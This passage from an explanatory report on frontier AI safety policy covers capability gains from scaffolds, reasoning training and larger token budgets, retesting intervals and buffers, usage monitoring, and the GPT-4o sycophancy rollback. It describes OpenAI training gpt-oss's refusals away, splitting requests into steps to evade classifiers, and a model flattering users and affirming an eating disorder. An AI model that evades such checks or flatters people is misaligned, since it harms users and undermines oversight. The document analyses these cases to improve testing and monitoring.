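A margin also has to cover enhancements that don't exist yet. In the same month, Lifland, Becker and Campos tried to estimate how fast these would accumulate. They wrote *Forecasting future gains due to post-training enhancements* for SaferAI, an organisation that assesses the risks of frontier models. They were mainly interested in open-weight and stolen models, because other people can keep improving those for years.

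They extended the list from Davidson and colleagues, adjusted each gain to an imagined average task, and noted when each method appeared. To combine the types, they multiplied the largest gain by the next largest raised to the power 0.6, the one after that raised to the power 0.36, and so on. Two types with gains of 100 and 10 therefore give a combined gain of about 400, instead of the 1,000 that simple multiplication would give.

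The discount rule gives a combined gain of roughly 45,000 when applied to their own totals for the five types in late 2023, whereas plain multiplication would give more than 800 million. The figure of 0.6 was a guess. They had expected different scaffolds to add little to one another, but in one published test a simple scaffold helped slightly more on top of LATS than it did alone.

Lifland and colleagues' central estimate was that the combined gain grew tenfold each year, or between 4 and 40 times with other plausible discounts. They rightly asked readers not to take the number too seriously. Many of the inputs were quick guesses, and the methods used increasing amounts of computation per answer over the period. The data also did not follow one base model through time, as a forecast for a leaked model would require. Lifland and colleagues expected diminishing returns on any one model, and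 doubted that any enhancement could make GPT-2 as good as GPT-4 at competitive programming.

By the end of the project, they also had serious doubts about the compute-equivalent gain itself, especially over long periods. They recommended experiments that apply many enhancements to one model and record the scores directly. Much of the later work did this, using models far more capable than any METR or SaferAI could use at the time.

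### Reasoning training

The largest new enhancement after 2023 was probably reasoning training, which uses reinforcement learning to teach a model to work through a problem at length before it answers. OpenAI released the first such model, o1, in 2024. Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models* (August 2025) estimated the effect of this training. It fitted a curve to the scores and training computation of OpenAI's earlier models, then used the curve to estimate how much training computation GPT-4o, probably the basis for o1, would have needed to match o1's scores.

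On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, the estimate was about 9 times as much computation. Estimates for other tests and for Anthropic's models ranged from roughly 1 to 100 times, with a central value of around 10. The reasoning training itself had probably used less than a fifth as much computation as the original training.

Some of the improvement came from training, and some from the longer answers that the training made useful. Epoch AI tried to separate the two with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which can answer with or without extended thinking, and found that training and longer answers contributed about equally. Because the gains multiply, an equal split of a tenfold gain would be a little over threefold from each. Extended thinking also made the model write 10 to 20 times as many tokens, so customers had to pay for that half of the improvement every time they used it.

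These figures have the same weaknesses as the ones from 2023. Epoch AI also had to guess which base model each reasoning model was built on, because OpenAI and Anthropic hadn't confirmed this. Still, reasoning training seems to have helped on a wider range of tasks than most earlier enhancements did. Only about 10% of the tests Epoch AI examined showed essentially no improvement. Epoch AI expected the benefits to stay largest in subjects such as mathematics and programming, where a computer can check the answer.

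For monitoring, this looks like METR's result with GPT-4 on a larger scale. A developer took a model it had already built and made it much more capable with a modest amount of further training. In these cases the developer released the improved model under a new name, which was at least an obvious occasion for new tests.

### More computation for each task

Users can get part of this improvement without training, by letting a model work for longer. In METR's 2024 experiment, the agents' scores had levelled off by 500,000 tokens. But in March 2026, AISI and the security firm Irregular reported in *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* that models released since November 2025 could make good use of 10 to 50 times more tokens than typical hacking tests allowed.

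On AISI's tasks, each doubling of the token budget raised the success rate by about the same number of percentage points. An attempt capped at 50 million tokens cost about $10 on average and always less than $60. Testing is expensive because testers have to repeat many tasks several times, but an attacker with one target doesn't. A developer therefore can't assume that an ability is out of attackers' reach just because it appears only at 50 million tokens.

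AISI later expressed the difference as a time horizon in *More compute, more capability* (2026). METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines a time horizon as the length of task, in human expert time, that a model is expected to complete with a given reliability. AISI set that reliability at 80% for its narrower hacking tasks. The best models had a horizon of roughly 2 hours with 2.5 million tokens and about 14 hours with 50 million.

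The token budget also changed how fast models appeared to improve. Over the previous year, the trend in time horizons was about 60% steeper at 50 million tokens than at 2.5 million, because newer models made better use of the larger budget. If a developer had based its safety margin on how much extra computation helped a 2024 model, that margin would probably be too small for a 2026 model, even if the original measurement was perfect.

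A fixed token budget limits models most on long tasks, which tend to need more tokens. AISI's simulated attack on a company network, called The Last Ones, would take an expert about 20 hours. No model finished it with a budget below 30 million tokens.

Results in other subjects were more mixed. McFadyen and colleagues compared six models on five sets of tasks outside hacking, using the same simple scaffold. When a model's working text grew too long, the scaffold replaced the earlier part with a summary so the model could continue. Raising budgets beyond their usual levels added about 12 percentage points on Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of expert-level questions. It added about the same in mathematics, though that figure comes from only 12 problems and varied widely between models. On two sets of programming tasks, the larger budgets added only 0.3 and 1.3 points.

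AISI nevertheless reports an improvement of about 25% on programming tasks when the budget rises from 1 million to 10 million tokens. The two findings are compatible because testers often give models as many as 7 million or 16 million tokens for these tasks, so most of the improvement comes below the budget at which McFadyen and colleagues started measuring. How important extra computation looks therefore depends partly on how many tokens the ordinary test already allowed.

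Extra computation also helps more when the model can find out whether its answers are correct. On Humanity's Last Exam, repeated submissions added 25 points when the model learned whether each answer was correct and 9 points when it didn't. Hacking often provides such feedback, because an attack either gets into the system or fails. Laboratory feedback on growing a pathogen is slower and less certain, so extra computation presumably adds less there, but these experiments didn't test that.

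### Better scaffolds on the same model

Extra tokens help little if the scaffold loses track of earlier work, so results with large budgets depend on the scaffold as well as the model. AISI acknowledged that it couldn't precisely separate the effect of the scaffold's design from the model's ability. But testers can hold the model fixed and swap the scaffold, as METR did in *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (2026).

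Claude Code and Codex are programming agents that Anthropic and OpenAI sell and have tuned for their own models. METR usually tests models with its own simpler software, and critics had suspected that this made the models look weaker than they were. METR therefore compared Claude Code with ReAct on Claude Opus 4.5, and Codex with Triframe on GPT-5. ReAct is a plain loop of actions and observations, while Triframe is a scaffold in which copies of the model propose and rate several actions before one is carried out.

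METR found no significant difference between Claude Code and ReAct, or between Codex and Triframe. When it repeatedly resampled the results to allow for chance, Claude Code came out ahead in 50.7% of the samples and Codex in 14.5%. Giving Claude Code four times as many tokens hardly changed its time horizon.

Part of the reason may be that the commercial agents are designed to work with a person present. GPT-5 in Codex often finished by offering further help to a user who didn't exist. Claude Opus 4.5 in Claude Code sometimes followed its plan to the end, found that the solution was poor, and submitted it anyway. METR thought that small changes to the prompts might moderately improve performance, and that a version of GPT-5 trained for Codex might do better.

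These results agree with METR's work on GPT-4, in which an elaborate agent was only slightly better than a basic one. They seem to conflict with *AI4AI at Test-Time*, in which new scaffolds made GPT-5.4-mini much more accurate. This may be because METR started with scaffolds that already worked well and tested general-purpose replacements, while in *AI4AI at Test-Time* other models wrote scaffolds specifically for GPT-5.4-mini. A developer that tests with a competent scaffold can probably ignore most new general-purpose ones. It should worry more about scaffolds built for a particular dangerous task, which it may never see.

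### Training an open model for the worst case

Anyone with a model's weights can combine all these methods with further training. To find out how much capability this could add, OpenAI attacked its own model, gpt-oss-120b, before publishing the weights in August 2025. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) calls the method malicious fine-tuning.

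OpenAI's researchers imagined an attacker with technical expertise, specialist data and at least a million dollars for computation, but without the means to build a comparable model from scratch. To simulate this attacker, they used the company's best reinforcement learning methods. They first trained the model's refusal rate down to nearly zero without reducing its general abilities. They then trained it further in biology, with a web browser and specialist material, and separately in hacking, with practice exercises and the usual tools.

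The main comparison was OpenAI's o3. OpenAI had judged that o3 was below the High threshold in its framework, which a model reaches in biology if it can give novices meaningful help to create known biological threats. For the biology tests, Wallace and colleagues used a version of o3 that didn't refuse. They also tested three leading Chinese open-weight models, DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen 3 Thinking, without malicious fine-tuning.

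Training substantially improved the model's performance in biology, partly because it now answered questions it had previously refused and partly because its skill improved. It still beat o3 on only one of OpenAI's four tests, by one point. On four further tests from SecureBio, a nonprofit, it roughly matched o3 on average and was 3 to 5 points ahead of DeepSeek R1 with a browser. It was worse than human experts at finding errors in laboratory procedures.

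Training barely improved hacking performance. The score on professional-level exercises rose slightly, within the margin of error, and stayed below o3's. In simulated networks, neither model succeeded without hints. The original gpt-oss had never refused the hacking exercises, so removing refusals couldn't raise its score, and browsing seldom helped. Most failures came from wasting time on slow commands, misusing tools or abandoning promising approaches too early, rather than from a lack of hacking knowledge. OpenAI had already trained the model extensively as an agent, and a little more training didn't fix these problems.

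The researchers also tried other ways to raise the hacking score, including training on a stronger model's successful attempts and choosing among several possible next steps, but none added more than 4 points. Letting the model retry was more promising but slow. They estimated that it would need 367 attempts per exercise to solve 75% of the professional set. An attacker could make that many attempts while searching public code for flaws, but hundreds of failed attempts on a live system would probably attract attention.

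Wallace and colleagues concluded that publishing gpt-oss might add a little to the biological abilities available from open models but wouldn't substantially advance the frontier. This conclusion contributed to OpenAI's decision to release it. The comparison was cautious in one respect, because the rival open models would presumably have scored higher with the same training.

The worst case may be worse than OpenAI found. Its researchers acknowledged that their training data was limited and their scaffolds simple. The test also covered only the methods they had in August 2025, and people can keep applying new ones to the same weights. A later scaffold might partly correct faults such as bad time management and giving up early. However, AISI found that older models gain less from large budgets, so gpt-oss may not improve as much as a 2026 model would. Only repeating the test with newer methods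 could settle this.

Comparing a new model with those already available can also hide a gradual rise in risk. If every developer releases an open model that is only slightly more dangerous than the last, each can truthfully report a small added risk while the total keeps rising. Wallace and colleagues recognised this and said developers should also consider the absolute level of risk. They expected that, at the current pace, even small open models might eventually reach OpenAI's High threshold.

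## 2023 to 2025: capability buffers and retesting intervals in the first frameworks

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind published their first frameworks between September 2023 and May 2024, before most of these measurements existed. The companies expected models to improve between tests but didn't know by how much. They therefore planned to leave a capability buffer, a gap between the ability measured in testing and the capability threshold, and to test again before a model could cross the threshold. This requires a reassessment trigger, which is a date, event or measured change that obliges the developer to assess a model again.

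### A sixfold buffer and a fourfold interval

Version 1.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2023) dealt mainly with capability gains during training. Thorough tests take a long time, and a model can become more capable while they run, so a company that tests only for the threshold itself may learn too late that the model has crossed it. Anthropic designed its tests to give a warning at a lower level of capability, and aimed for a sixfold difference in effective compute between the warning and the threshold. It promised to retest after every fourfold increase in effective compute, even in the middle of a training run.

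Suppose a model scores just below the warning level, so it needs six times its present effective compute to reach the threshold. The next test is due when its effective compute has grown fourfold. It would still need 6/4 = 1.5 times that amount to reach the threshold, which gives the company room to finish the tests and stop training if necessary.

Anthropic tracked effective compute through measures such as how well a model predicts text it hasn't seen. This works for pre-training, but adding a scaffold or a search tool doesn't change the figure. The policy therefore had a second trigger, a test every three months, to detect improvements in fine-tuning and tools.

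Anthropic's threshold also accounted for some later improvement. A model reached the next level of danger if it had certain abilities immediately or could gain them through post-training that cost less than 1% of the model's total training cost. This covered a thief who fine-tuned a stolen model with the best methods Anthropic knew of, but not methods yet to be invented. Anthropic had to rely on the buffer and the three-month test for those.

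### The same idea with different numbers

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023) and Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (May 2024) also tied testing to effective compute. Anthropic changed the timing of its tests in version 2.0 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (October 2024) and kept the new timing in versions 2.1 and 2.2.

| Framework | When to test again | Buffer | Models already released |
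|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, version 1.0 | After every fourfold increase in effective compute, and every three months | Sixfold | A rule for released models that turn out to pass the warning tests |
| OpenAI, beta version | After any non-trivial change, including a more than twofold increase or a major algorithmic breakthrough | No figure | Tests "before, during, and after training" |
| Google, version 1.0 | Every sixfold increase, and every three months of fine-tuning progress | Sixfold, or three months of fine-tuning | No separate rule |
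| Anthropic, versions 2.0 to 2.2 | After a fourfold increase, or after six months of accumulated enhancements | No figure | Preliminary checks on new and existing models, "as needed" |

OpenAI's framework called for retesting after a smaller increase in effective compute than Anthropic's did, so 16-fold growth would trigger about four tests at OpenAI and two at Anthropic. The blogger Zvi welcomed the difference in *On OpenAI's Preparedness Framework*. OpenAI set no numerical buffer, but its restrictions applied when a model reached a risk level or when staff forecast that it would. The team responsible sent a monthly report to an internal advisory group, the company's leaders and the board. The team also had to test versions fine-tuned for particular kinds of misuse and without safeguards.

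Google made its buffer the same size as its testing interval. It wanted warning tests that a model would pass before it came within a sixfold increase in effective compute, or three months of fine-tuning, of the threshold. Unlike Anthropic's buffer, this left no margin beyond the testing interval, so a model that grew almost sixfold and also gained from almost three months of fine-tuning could presumably cross the threshold before its next test. However, Google's buffer explicitly allowed for fine-tuning, while Anthropic expressed its buffer only in effective compute. Google described the intervals as an aim and planned to have the framework working by early 2025.

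### What the rules required for released models

These frameworks mostly addressed future models. Anthropic stated in version 1.0 that its commitments primarily concerned future versions of Claude and did not alter current uses. The retesting rule applied "during model training and fine-tuning", so it is unclear whether it still covered finished models. Anthropic's *Reflections on our Responsible Scaling Policy* reports that in practice the company retested its most capable model every three months to account for better fine-tuning. Testing only the strongest model saves a lot of work, and it is reasonable if new methods help that model at least as much as they help older models. AISI later found that newer models make better use of large token budgets, which supports this assumption, at least for hacking.

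Version 1.0 contained one rule for a released model that turned out to be more capable than its tests had indicated. If Anthropic found that such a model could pass the warning tests, it would stop supplying the model to new customers and check existing uses for serious risks. It expected that most existing customers could keep using the model, because a model that had just passed the warning level should still be below the threshold. In an emergency, Anthropic would add the minimum safeguards needed to continue serving them responsibly, then investigate what had gone wrong.

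This is a fairly measured deployment correction. But the rule covered models that testers had "under-elicited", so it arguably didn't apply to an ability that arrived later. The June scaffold for the invented model Larch, for example, didn't exist when the company first tested the model. Anthropic would probably have responded to both cases the same way, but that wasn't in the policy. The policy's plan for a pause in training also relied on old results, because customers would keep the current models on the grounds that those had already passed their safety evaluations.

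OpenAI's promise to test after training could cover a released model, and it planned to update its tests using evidence of real-world misuse. However, one of its example scenarios focuses on a model still in training. Staff discover a much more effective prompting technique and forecast that the model will reach the highest level of hacking risk within six months. OpenAI halts the model's development until it has enough protection. The scenario includes no check of models already released, although customers could use the new technique on them immediately.

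Google counted abilities that could result from "reasonably foreseeable" fine-tuning and scaffolding, so before release its testers had to consider later changes. But "three months of fine-tuning progress" most naturally means Google's own progress. On that reading, a model that Google no longer fine-tuned might never be due for another test, even if other people kept building better scaffolds for it.

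In October 2024, Anthropic clarified that its preliminary checks covered existing models. If a model needed stronger safeguards than the company could provide immediately, Anthropic would use interim measures, such as blocking some answers or switching users to a weaker model on certain subjects. If those weren't enough, it would withdraw the model and replace it with one below the capability threshold.

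By March 2025, other companies had published varying rules on when to test. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) compared twelve frameworks and found provisions on the timing of tests in nine. Amazon promised to retest released models before any major update that could meaningfully improve them. That rule would have covered Larch's April update but not the stranger's scaffold in June. Microsoft promised a quick check at least every six months to look for gains from fine-tuning and tools. Naver, a South Korean company, planned quarterly tests, or earlier ones if performance had increased sixfold. A draft from xAI mentioned tests only before public release. Google's second version replaced fixed intervals with regular tests, which the company might run more often if progress made its buffer look inadequate.

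### How a buffer can run out

Consider an invented model that scores just below the warning level in January, with a sixfold buffer between it and the threshold. The developer releases it. In February, the developer fine-tunes the model, with a compute-equivalent gain of 5. In March, a customer builds a scaffold with a gain of 3. Either enhancement alone would leave the model below the threshold. If the gains multiply, the total is

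5 × 3 = 15

which is 2.5 times as much as the buffer allows for. Nobody has started a new pre-training run, so a trigger based only on training growth might not go off. A three-month rule would require a test in April. A six-month rule would allow the developer to wait until July.

Real gains may not multiply, because two enhancements often correct the same mistakes. If the February training teaches the model to check its code and the March scaffold makes it check its code, the scaffold may add very little. In the extreme case the total stays at 5 and the buffer holds. With the discount that Lifland and colleagues used for overlap, the total would be

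5 × 3^0.6 ≈ 9.7

This is still well over 6. The buffer would hold only if the scaffold improved the fine-tuned model by a factor of less than 1.2.

The two gains may also come from different tasks. Fine-tuning that gives a factor of 5 in ordinary programming might give much less in hacking, and only the gain in hacking uses up a buffer for hacking. If the developer's testers already used a good scaffold in January, a new scaffold adds only the difference between the two. METR's comparison of Claude Code and Codex with simpler scaffolds suggests that this difference can be close to zero.

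But one enhancement can make another more effective, as Larch's new scaffold did for the April update, so the combined gain can exceed the product of their separate gains. A developer therefore has to test the enhancements together to know how much of its buffer remains.

In a footnote to version 2.2, Anthropic multiplied three gains to estimate that frontier models had advanced by about 35 times a year in effective terms: 4.2 times from more training computation, 2.8 times from better algorithms and 3 times, which it called an informal estimate, from post-training enhancements. The calculation treats enhancements as multiplying the gains from training, but doesn't establish whether one enhancement multiplies the gains from another.

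### Anthropic's review of its first year

When Anthropic introduced version 2.0, it also reported on how well it had followed version 1.0. The report, which is still on the company's policy page (Anthropic, 2026), lists four shortfalls.

Anthropic finished its most recent evaluations three days after the three-month interval ended. It said the delay had let its teams improve their elicitation and produce better tests. It also considered the definition of the interval ambiguous. It clarified the definition and lengthened the interval to six months so that teams wouldn't have to rush.

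Anthropic also fell short on the tests for autonomous abilities. It replaced the placeholder tasks named in version 1.0 with others without formally changing the policy. It believed the new tasks better measured whether a model could do work that takes an expert two to eight hours.

The missing elicitation was more serious. Some tests hadn't used chain-of-thought prompting, which asks a model to reason step by step, or best-of-N, which takes the best of several attempts. Both were well known by 2024. Anthropic said that its internal report had disclosed the omissions, that it considered the risk of substantial under-elicitation low, and that it had begun to track such gaps systematically.

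A member of Anthropic's Alignment Stress-Testing team put this differently in the discussion of *Anthropic rewrote its RSP*, an online critique of the new version. The employee said the under-elicitation had been significant, but the models were so far from the thresholds that better elicitation was unlikely to take them across. This defence is more convincing. Estimates from Davidson and colleagues suggest that the gain from choosing the best of many answers can exceed a sixfold buffer in mathematics, although it may have been much smaller in the subjects Anthropic was testing.

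Finally, in one domain that it didn't name, Anthropic hadn't designed its tests to establish the sixfold buffer. It said existing techniques couldn't support confident predictions about a buffer, so it had used observations and rough forecasts instead. It thought the risk was minimal while abilities improved fairly smoothly with scale, but accepted that it might need numerical predictions later.

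Anthropic judged that all four shortfalls posed minimal risk, and concluded that it needed more flexible rules and better tracking of its own compliance. The review clearly supports better tracking, but the case for more flexible rules is harder to assess. The three-day delay did very little harm, and in the case of the untested buffer, Anthropic had promised a measurement nobody knew how to make. However, Anthropic did know how to do the missing elicitation, and more flexible rules wouldn't have prevented that failure.

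### Three months or six

Under the new rule, Anthropic first checked whether a model was "notably more capable" than the last model it had comprehensively assessed. A model met this standard if it showed a fourfold increase in effective compute on relevant automated tests, or if six months of fine-tuning and other elicitation methods had accumulated. Anthropic measured the second condition in calendar time because it had no better way to estimate the effect of those methods. It aimed to finish the full assessment within about a month of either trigger.

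The comprehensive assessment also became more demanding in some respects. Anthropic had to make the case that a model was unlikely to reach a threshold without surprising advances in widely accessible enhancements, allowing a margin for gains from customers fine-tuning the model or thieves modifying it in the following months. If the company couldn't do so, it would treat the model as having crossed the threshold. Staff also had to forecast how much the model would improve by the next round of tests, though Anthropic conceded that these forecasts would be informal.

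In arguing for the longer interval, Anthropic said that quarterly deadlines had made teams prioritize frequent testing over thorough testing and better methods. This is plausible. A hurried test that leaves out step-by-step reasoning can be worse than no test, because it may give the company false confidence. Larch also shows that more frequent tests don't always find a problem sooner. The scaffold that took Larch past the threshold appeared in June, so testing every three months or every six would have found the problem in July.

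If a major enhancement is equally likely to appear at any time, though, the longer interval raises the average wait for the next test from six weeks to three months, and the longest wait from three months to six. The change looks more significant under Anthropic's own estimate that enhancements improve models threefold a year, which is a factor of about 1.3 in three months and 1.7 in six. Suppose Anthropic tested a model just below the old warning level, then released a successor with almost four times the effective compute, which didn't require a new full assessment. The total increase could reach about 4 × 1.3 = 5.2 after three months, just inside a sixfold buffer, and 4 × 1.7 = 6.8 after six months, outside it.

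This is a worst case that assumes the gains multiply and depends heavily on an informal estimate. With the tenfold annual growth that Lifland and colleagues estimated, even the three-month rule would have failed, because the total would be about 7, which exceeds the sixfold buffer. But Anthropic dropped that buffer in the same revision, so outsiders no longer had a fixed number to check the new interval against. Anthropic said that the science wasn't mature enough to set a precise buffer and that specific methods go out of date. Those are good reasons to distrust the figure of six, but they are also reasons to test more often, because a company that can't measure its safety margin doesn't know how long it will last.

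In *Anthropic rewrote its RSP*, Zach Stein-Perlman objected that Anthropic promised to check "routinely" whether six months had passed. He thought it should instead promise a comprehensive assessment at least every six months. The Anthropic employee in the discussion didn't see the problem. The difference would be small in practice if the company paid attention, since it is easy to notice that six months have passed. But outsiders can verify a fixed deadline more easily, as the admission about the three days showed.

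Another critic, commenting on *Anthropic's updated Responsible Scaling Policy*, objected that employees could now design the tests as they went along and send the results to a chief executive with a strong incentive to release the model. Anthropic responded to such concerns by arguing that tests fixed in advance may miss new risks or give warnings too early, and that its best tests changed too often for the board to approve each one. Even if Anthropic is right, this flexibility may have made its compliance harder to judge.

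Anthropic could have compromised by keeping a short automated check every three months, with the latest scaffolds, and running the full assessment every six. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025), an account of practices at its member companies, reported that developers can complete mostly automated comparisons with earlier models within days. It put tests of the specific skills that a novice lacks and would need to build a weapon at a few days to a couple of weeks, or longer if the results are worrying. Anthropic's preliminary assessments came close to this compromise, but they had no fixed date.

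### When a developer can reverse a release

The right interval also depends on what a developer can do if a test goes badly. The Frontier Model Forum discussed how the ease of reversing a release affects when developers need to test, though it didn't cover monitoring for harm after release. A developer that can change or restrict a model quickly can gather some of its safety evidence while people are using the model, but otherwise it needs that evidence before release.

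A developer might give trusted partners access to a hosted model, with a low cap on requests, while its staff finish the slower tests. According to the Frontier Model Forum, some developers also set up safeguards that should be strong enough for any likely test result, then continue testing during a limited release. If the results are worse than expected, the developer can close access. Before publishing open weights, a developer would have to finish the same tests and allow for years of later enhancements.

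The Frontier Model Forum cautioned that reversibility mainly helps with risks that grow gradually. If people start using a model to write fraudulent emails, for example, the developer can see the misuse increase and tighten its limits before most of the damage is done. If a single answer could do the damage, as with a design for a pathogen, a hosted model needs almost as much testing before release as an open one.

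Some dangers also arise before release. A sophisticated attacker might steal the weights during training, and a model with strong autonomous abilities might take unexpected actions inside the company. The Frontier Model Forum therefore recommended earlier attention to these abilities. Misuse by people with few resources usually requires wide access to the model, so developers can test for it closer to release.

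A release also becomes harder to reverse over time. In its first week, a hosted model may have a few hundred customers who can easily go back to the previous one. Six months later, many more may depend on it, including some for whom a sudden shutdown would be dangerous, as O'Brien and colleagues had warned. A developer that waits six months to retest may therefore get its first bad result after the model has become much harder to withdraw.

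## 2025 to 2026: monitoring models in use and the rollback of GPT-4o

Between scheduled tests, a developer that hosts its own model can learn about it from users' requests and the model's answers. Outsiders also send the developer evidence.

### What a developer can observe

Safeguard classifiers are the fastest source because they run during the conversation. A classifier estimates how likely a request or an answer is to be harmful. If the estimate is above a chosen cut-off, the system blocks the answer or takes a milder step.

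A Frontier Model Forum report on safeguards lists several ways to build a monitor. Content filters look for particular kinds of material. A prompted classifier is a language model with written instructions on what to flag, so staff can change it quickly by rewriting the instructions. A custom-trained classifier learns from labelled examples. A linear probe applies a simple formula to numbers the main model already computes as it runs, so it needs little extra computation.

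Classifiers also let the developer track how many requests are flagged on each subject. If the number for one subject doubles in a week, a new jailbreak may be circulating, or the subject may just have been in the news. The main weakness of classifiers is that they can miss context. The Frontier Model Forum notes that a model trained to refuse a harmful request may comply when someone splits the request into steps, and the same trick presumably works on a classifier that judges each message separately.

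Slower review of stored conversations can catch some of these cases. A larger model or a person reads a whole conversation, or several from the same account, hours or days later. By then the user has the answers, but the developer can still close the account and use the example to improve its classifier. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in 2026. For that model, it improved how its safeguards handle context across conversations and widened its monitoring of high-risk users.

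In an account investigation, investigators start with a suspicious account and try to establish who is behind it and what else they are doing. They can compare payment details, network addresses, working hours and wording to find other accounts that belong to the same group. In *Safe beyond sale*, an essay for the Ada Lovelace Institute, Stein and Dunlop (2024) reported that some companies were already scanning chats to find and close the accounts of state-backed hackers. A developer can also keep a suspicious customer under tighter limits. For example, OpenAI makes GPT-6 Astra refuse a wider range of hacking requests from accounts the company considers higher risk.

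Bug bounties pay outsiders to report faults, including jailbreaks. The developer can fix each jailbreak and keep it as a test for later models. OpenAI similarly checked GPT-6 Astra against jailbreaks from earlier rounds of testing. However, a bounty for jailbreaks gives nobody a reason to report new capabilities in the model.

Ordinary users send reports too, from a click on a thumbs-down button to a detailed complaint. These reports are most useful for finding faults that annoy or alarm people. They are less useful for finding new capabilities, because users seldom complain when a model does a difficult task unexpectedly well, and someone using it to break into a company has reason to keep quiet.

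OpenAI, Anthropic and other companies also publish reports on misuse they have found. Other developers can check whether the methods described work on their own models. But these reports usually appear after an investigation has ended, and they cover only the cases a company caught and chose to disclose. A rise in published cases may therefore mean more misuse or just better detection.

Finally, the developer or an outside institute can retest the model with newer scaffolds and larger token budgets than the original testers had, and with the safeguards switched off.

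### What people tried and what the model could do

Usage logs record only what people have tried, so a developer has to retest a model to find out what else it can do. Logs may occasionally reveal an unexpected ability, such as when a customer's agent solves a security problem that the developer thought was beyond the model, but only if somebody attempts the task and the developer recognises the result. If the developer finds no successful attack in the logs, the model may be incapable of one, nobody may have tried, or someone may have split the work across several accounts.

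Testers can find an ability before any user thinks to try it. The developer of the invented model Larch could have read every request from January to July without learning that Larch could solve 66 hacking exercises. It learned this from the July test, but it couldn't tell from the test whether anyone had used the ability. Testing and monitoring requests work best together. After the July result, the developer would know to search its logs for signs of the June scaffold, and a cluster of strange requests in May would have been a good reason to test early.

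### False alarms, privacy and hidden uses

Dangerous requests are rare, so even an accurate classifier mostly flags harmless ones. Suppose a service handles 10 million conversations a day, and 10 of them are serious attempts to cause harm. Its classifier catches 90% of those attempts and wrongly flags only 0.1% of everything else. The daily number of alerts is about

0.9 × 10 + 0.001 × 10,000,000 ≈ 10,009

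and only 9 of them are real. If each alert takes a person five minutes to check, the company needs more than 100 reviewers working eight-hour days. If the classifier also blocks whatever it flags, about 10,000 people a day lose an answer for no good reason.

The company could first use a slower, better classifier to reread the flagged conversations. If that classifier clears 99% of the false alarms and keeps 90% of the real attempts, about 108 alerts remain, which two people can check in a day. But the company would then find about 8 of the 10 attempts instead of 9. It could lower the first cut-off to catch more, but that would also increase the false alarms.

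Reviewing old conversations also requires storing them, and many are private. OpenAI acknowledged in 2025 that people had begun to use ChatGPT for deeply personal advice. The longer a company stores such records, the more a thief could steal or a government could demand, and some business customers don't want the developer to keep any. But if the company deletes conversations after 30 days and learns in June about a kind of misuse that began in March, it can't find the early cases.

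Stein and Dunlop warned that government scanning of people's chats would limit political freedom. They mentioned monitoring only businesses that deploy autonomous agents or work in high-risk industries, which would exempt most private users but miss an individual who misuses an ordinary chatbot. They also pointed to experiments with sharing usage data while protecting privacy, including software that lets researchers analyse data without seeing it.

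Many uses of a model are hidden from its developer inside customers' products. Stein and Dunlop write that a model's host knows which companies connect to it, those companies know more about how people use their applications, and the people affected may know about harm that nobody else has noticed. If a recruiter uses a model to screen job applications, for example, the developer may see a CV and a request for a score, but it won't see that the applicant lost an interview because the score was biased. In 2024, companies reported such incidents only through voluntary programmes, but laws have since made some reports compulsory. With open-weight models, even the host's knowledge of who connects is missing because, as AISI points out, people can run copies on private systems beyond any monitoring.

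### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI's rollback of GPT-4o is the best-documented case of a developer noticing a fault in a model already in use and reversing it. At the time, about 500 million people used ChatGPT each week. OpenAI had added GPT-4o to ChatGPT in May 2024 and, by early May 2025, had released five major updates to its personality and helpfulness. Each update involved new post-training. OpenAI often tested many small changes separately, then combined them in a single model and evaluated it for launch.

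The April 2025 update made ChatGPT sycophantic, meaning it tried to please users at the expense of honesty or good sense. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the longer of two accounts the company published, acknowledges that the model not only flattered users but also validated doubts, fuelled anger, urged impulsive actions and reinforced negative emotions. *The User Is Always… a Genius!*, a news article about the episode, describes a test in which a user pretended to have an eating disorder and asked for affirmations, and ChatGPT responded by celebrating the hunger.

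OpenAI had meant the update to make better use of user feedback, memory and newer data, among other things. One change was an extra reward signal from the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons. OpenAI combines several signals into the score that guides reinforcement learning. It thought the changes had together weakened its main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. OpenAI's shorter, earlier account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, attributes the sycophancy to too much focus on short-term feedback.

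A simplified example with invented numbers shows how harmless-looking changes can do this. A user asks about a bad business plan. The main signal gives an honest answer 0.9 and a flattering one 0.5, while users' thumbs give them 0.4 and 0.9. If the main signal has weight w and the thumbs have the rest, the honest answer scores higher when

0.9w + 0.4(1 − w) > 0.5w + 0.9(1 − w)

which is true when w is above about 0.56. Suppose w starts at 0.70 and each of three changes lowers it by 0.05. Any one change, or any two, would leave the honest answer ahead. All three together bring w down to 0.55, and training begins to favour flattery. OpenAI likewise reported that each of its changes had looked beneficial on its own.

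### Why the checks didn't stop it

Before launch, the update generally did well on OpenAI's offline evaluations, which are fixed sets of questions on subjects such as mathematics, coding, chat and personality. It also did well in an A/B test, in which OpenAI gave the new version to a small number of users and compared their reactions with those of other users. It had presumably passed the company's safety evaluations too, since OpenAI runs those before an A/B test. The safety evaluations mostly covered direct harm by malicious users, along with high-stakes questions on subjects such as suicide and health.

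OpenAI also had experienced staff talk to each new model, in sessions it called "vibe checks". Some of them felt that the updated GPT-4o's behaviour was slightly off, though they didn't explicitly identify sycophancy, and some were more worried about tone and style. Despite these concerns, OpenAI launched the update, which had good test results, because users in the A/B test had liked it. OpenAI later called this the wrong decision.

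The A/B test was a poor check for this fault because it relied partly on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and the update had trained the model to do well on those same ratings. A model that had learned to please people in the short term would therefore score well. The testers' impressions were less precise but independent of the ratings.

An update also received less scrutiny than a new flagship model would have. OpenAI tested for severe risks, such as help with cyberattacks or biological weapons, only in models that might be at the frontier. It used red teaming, in which people deliberately attack a model to find faults, only on those models and on risky new kinds of product. It published a system card, which describes its safety testing, only for big launches. Because OpenAI expected the April changes to be fairly subtle, it didn't announce them in advance, and its release notes said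 too little about them. Outside researchers therefore had no particular reason to examine the new version.

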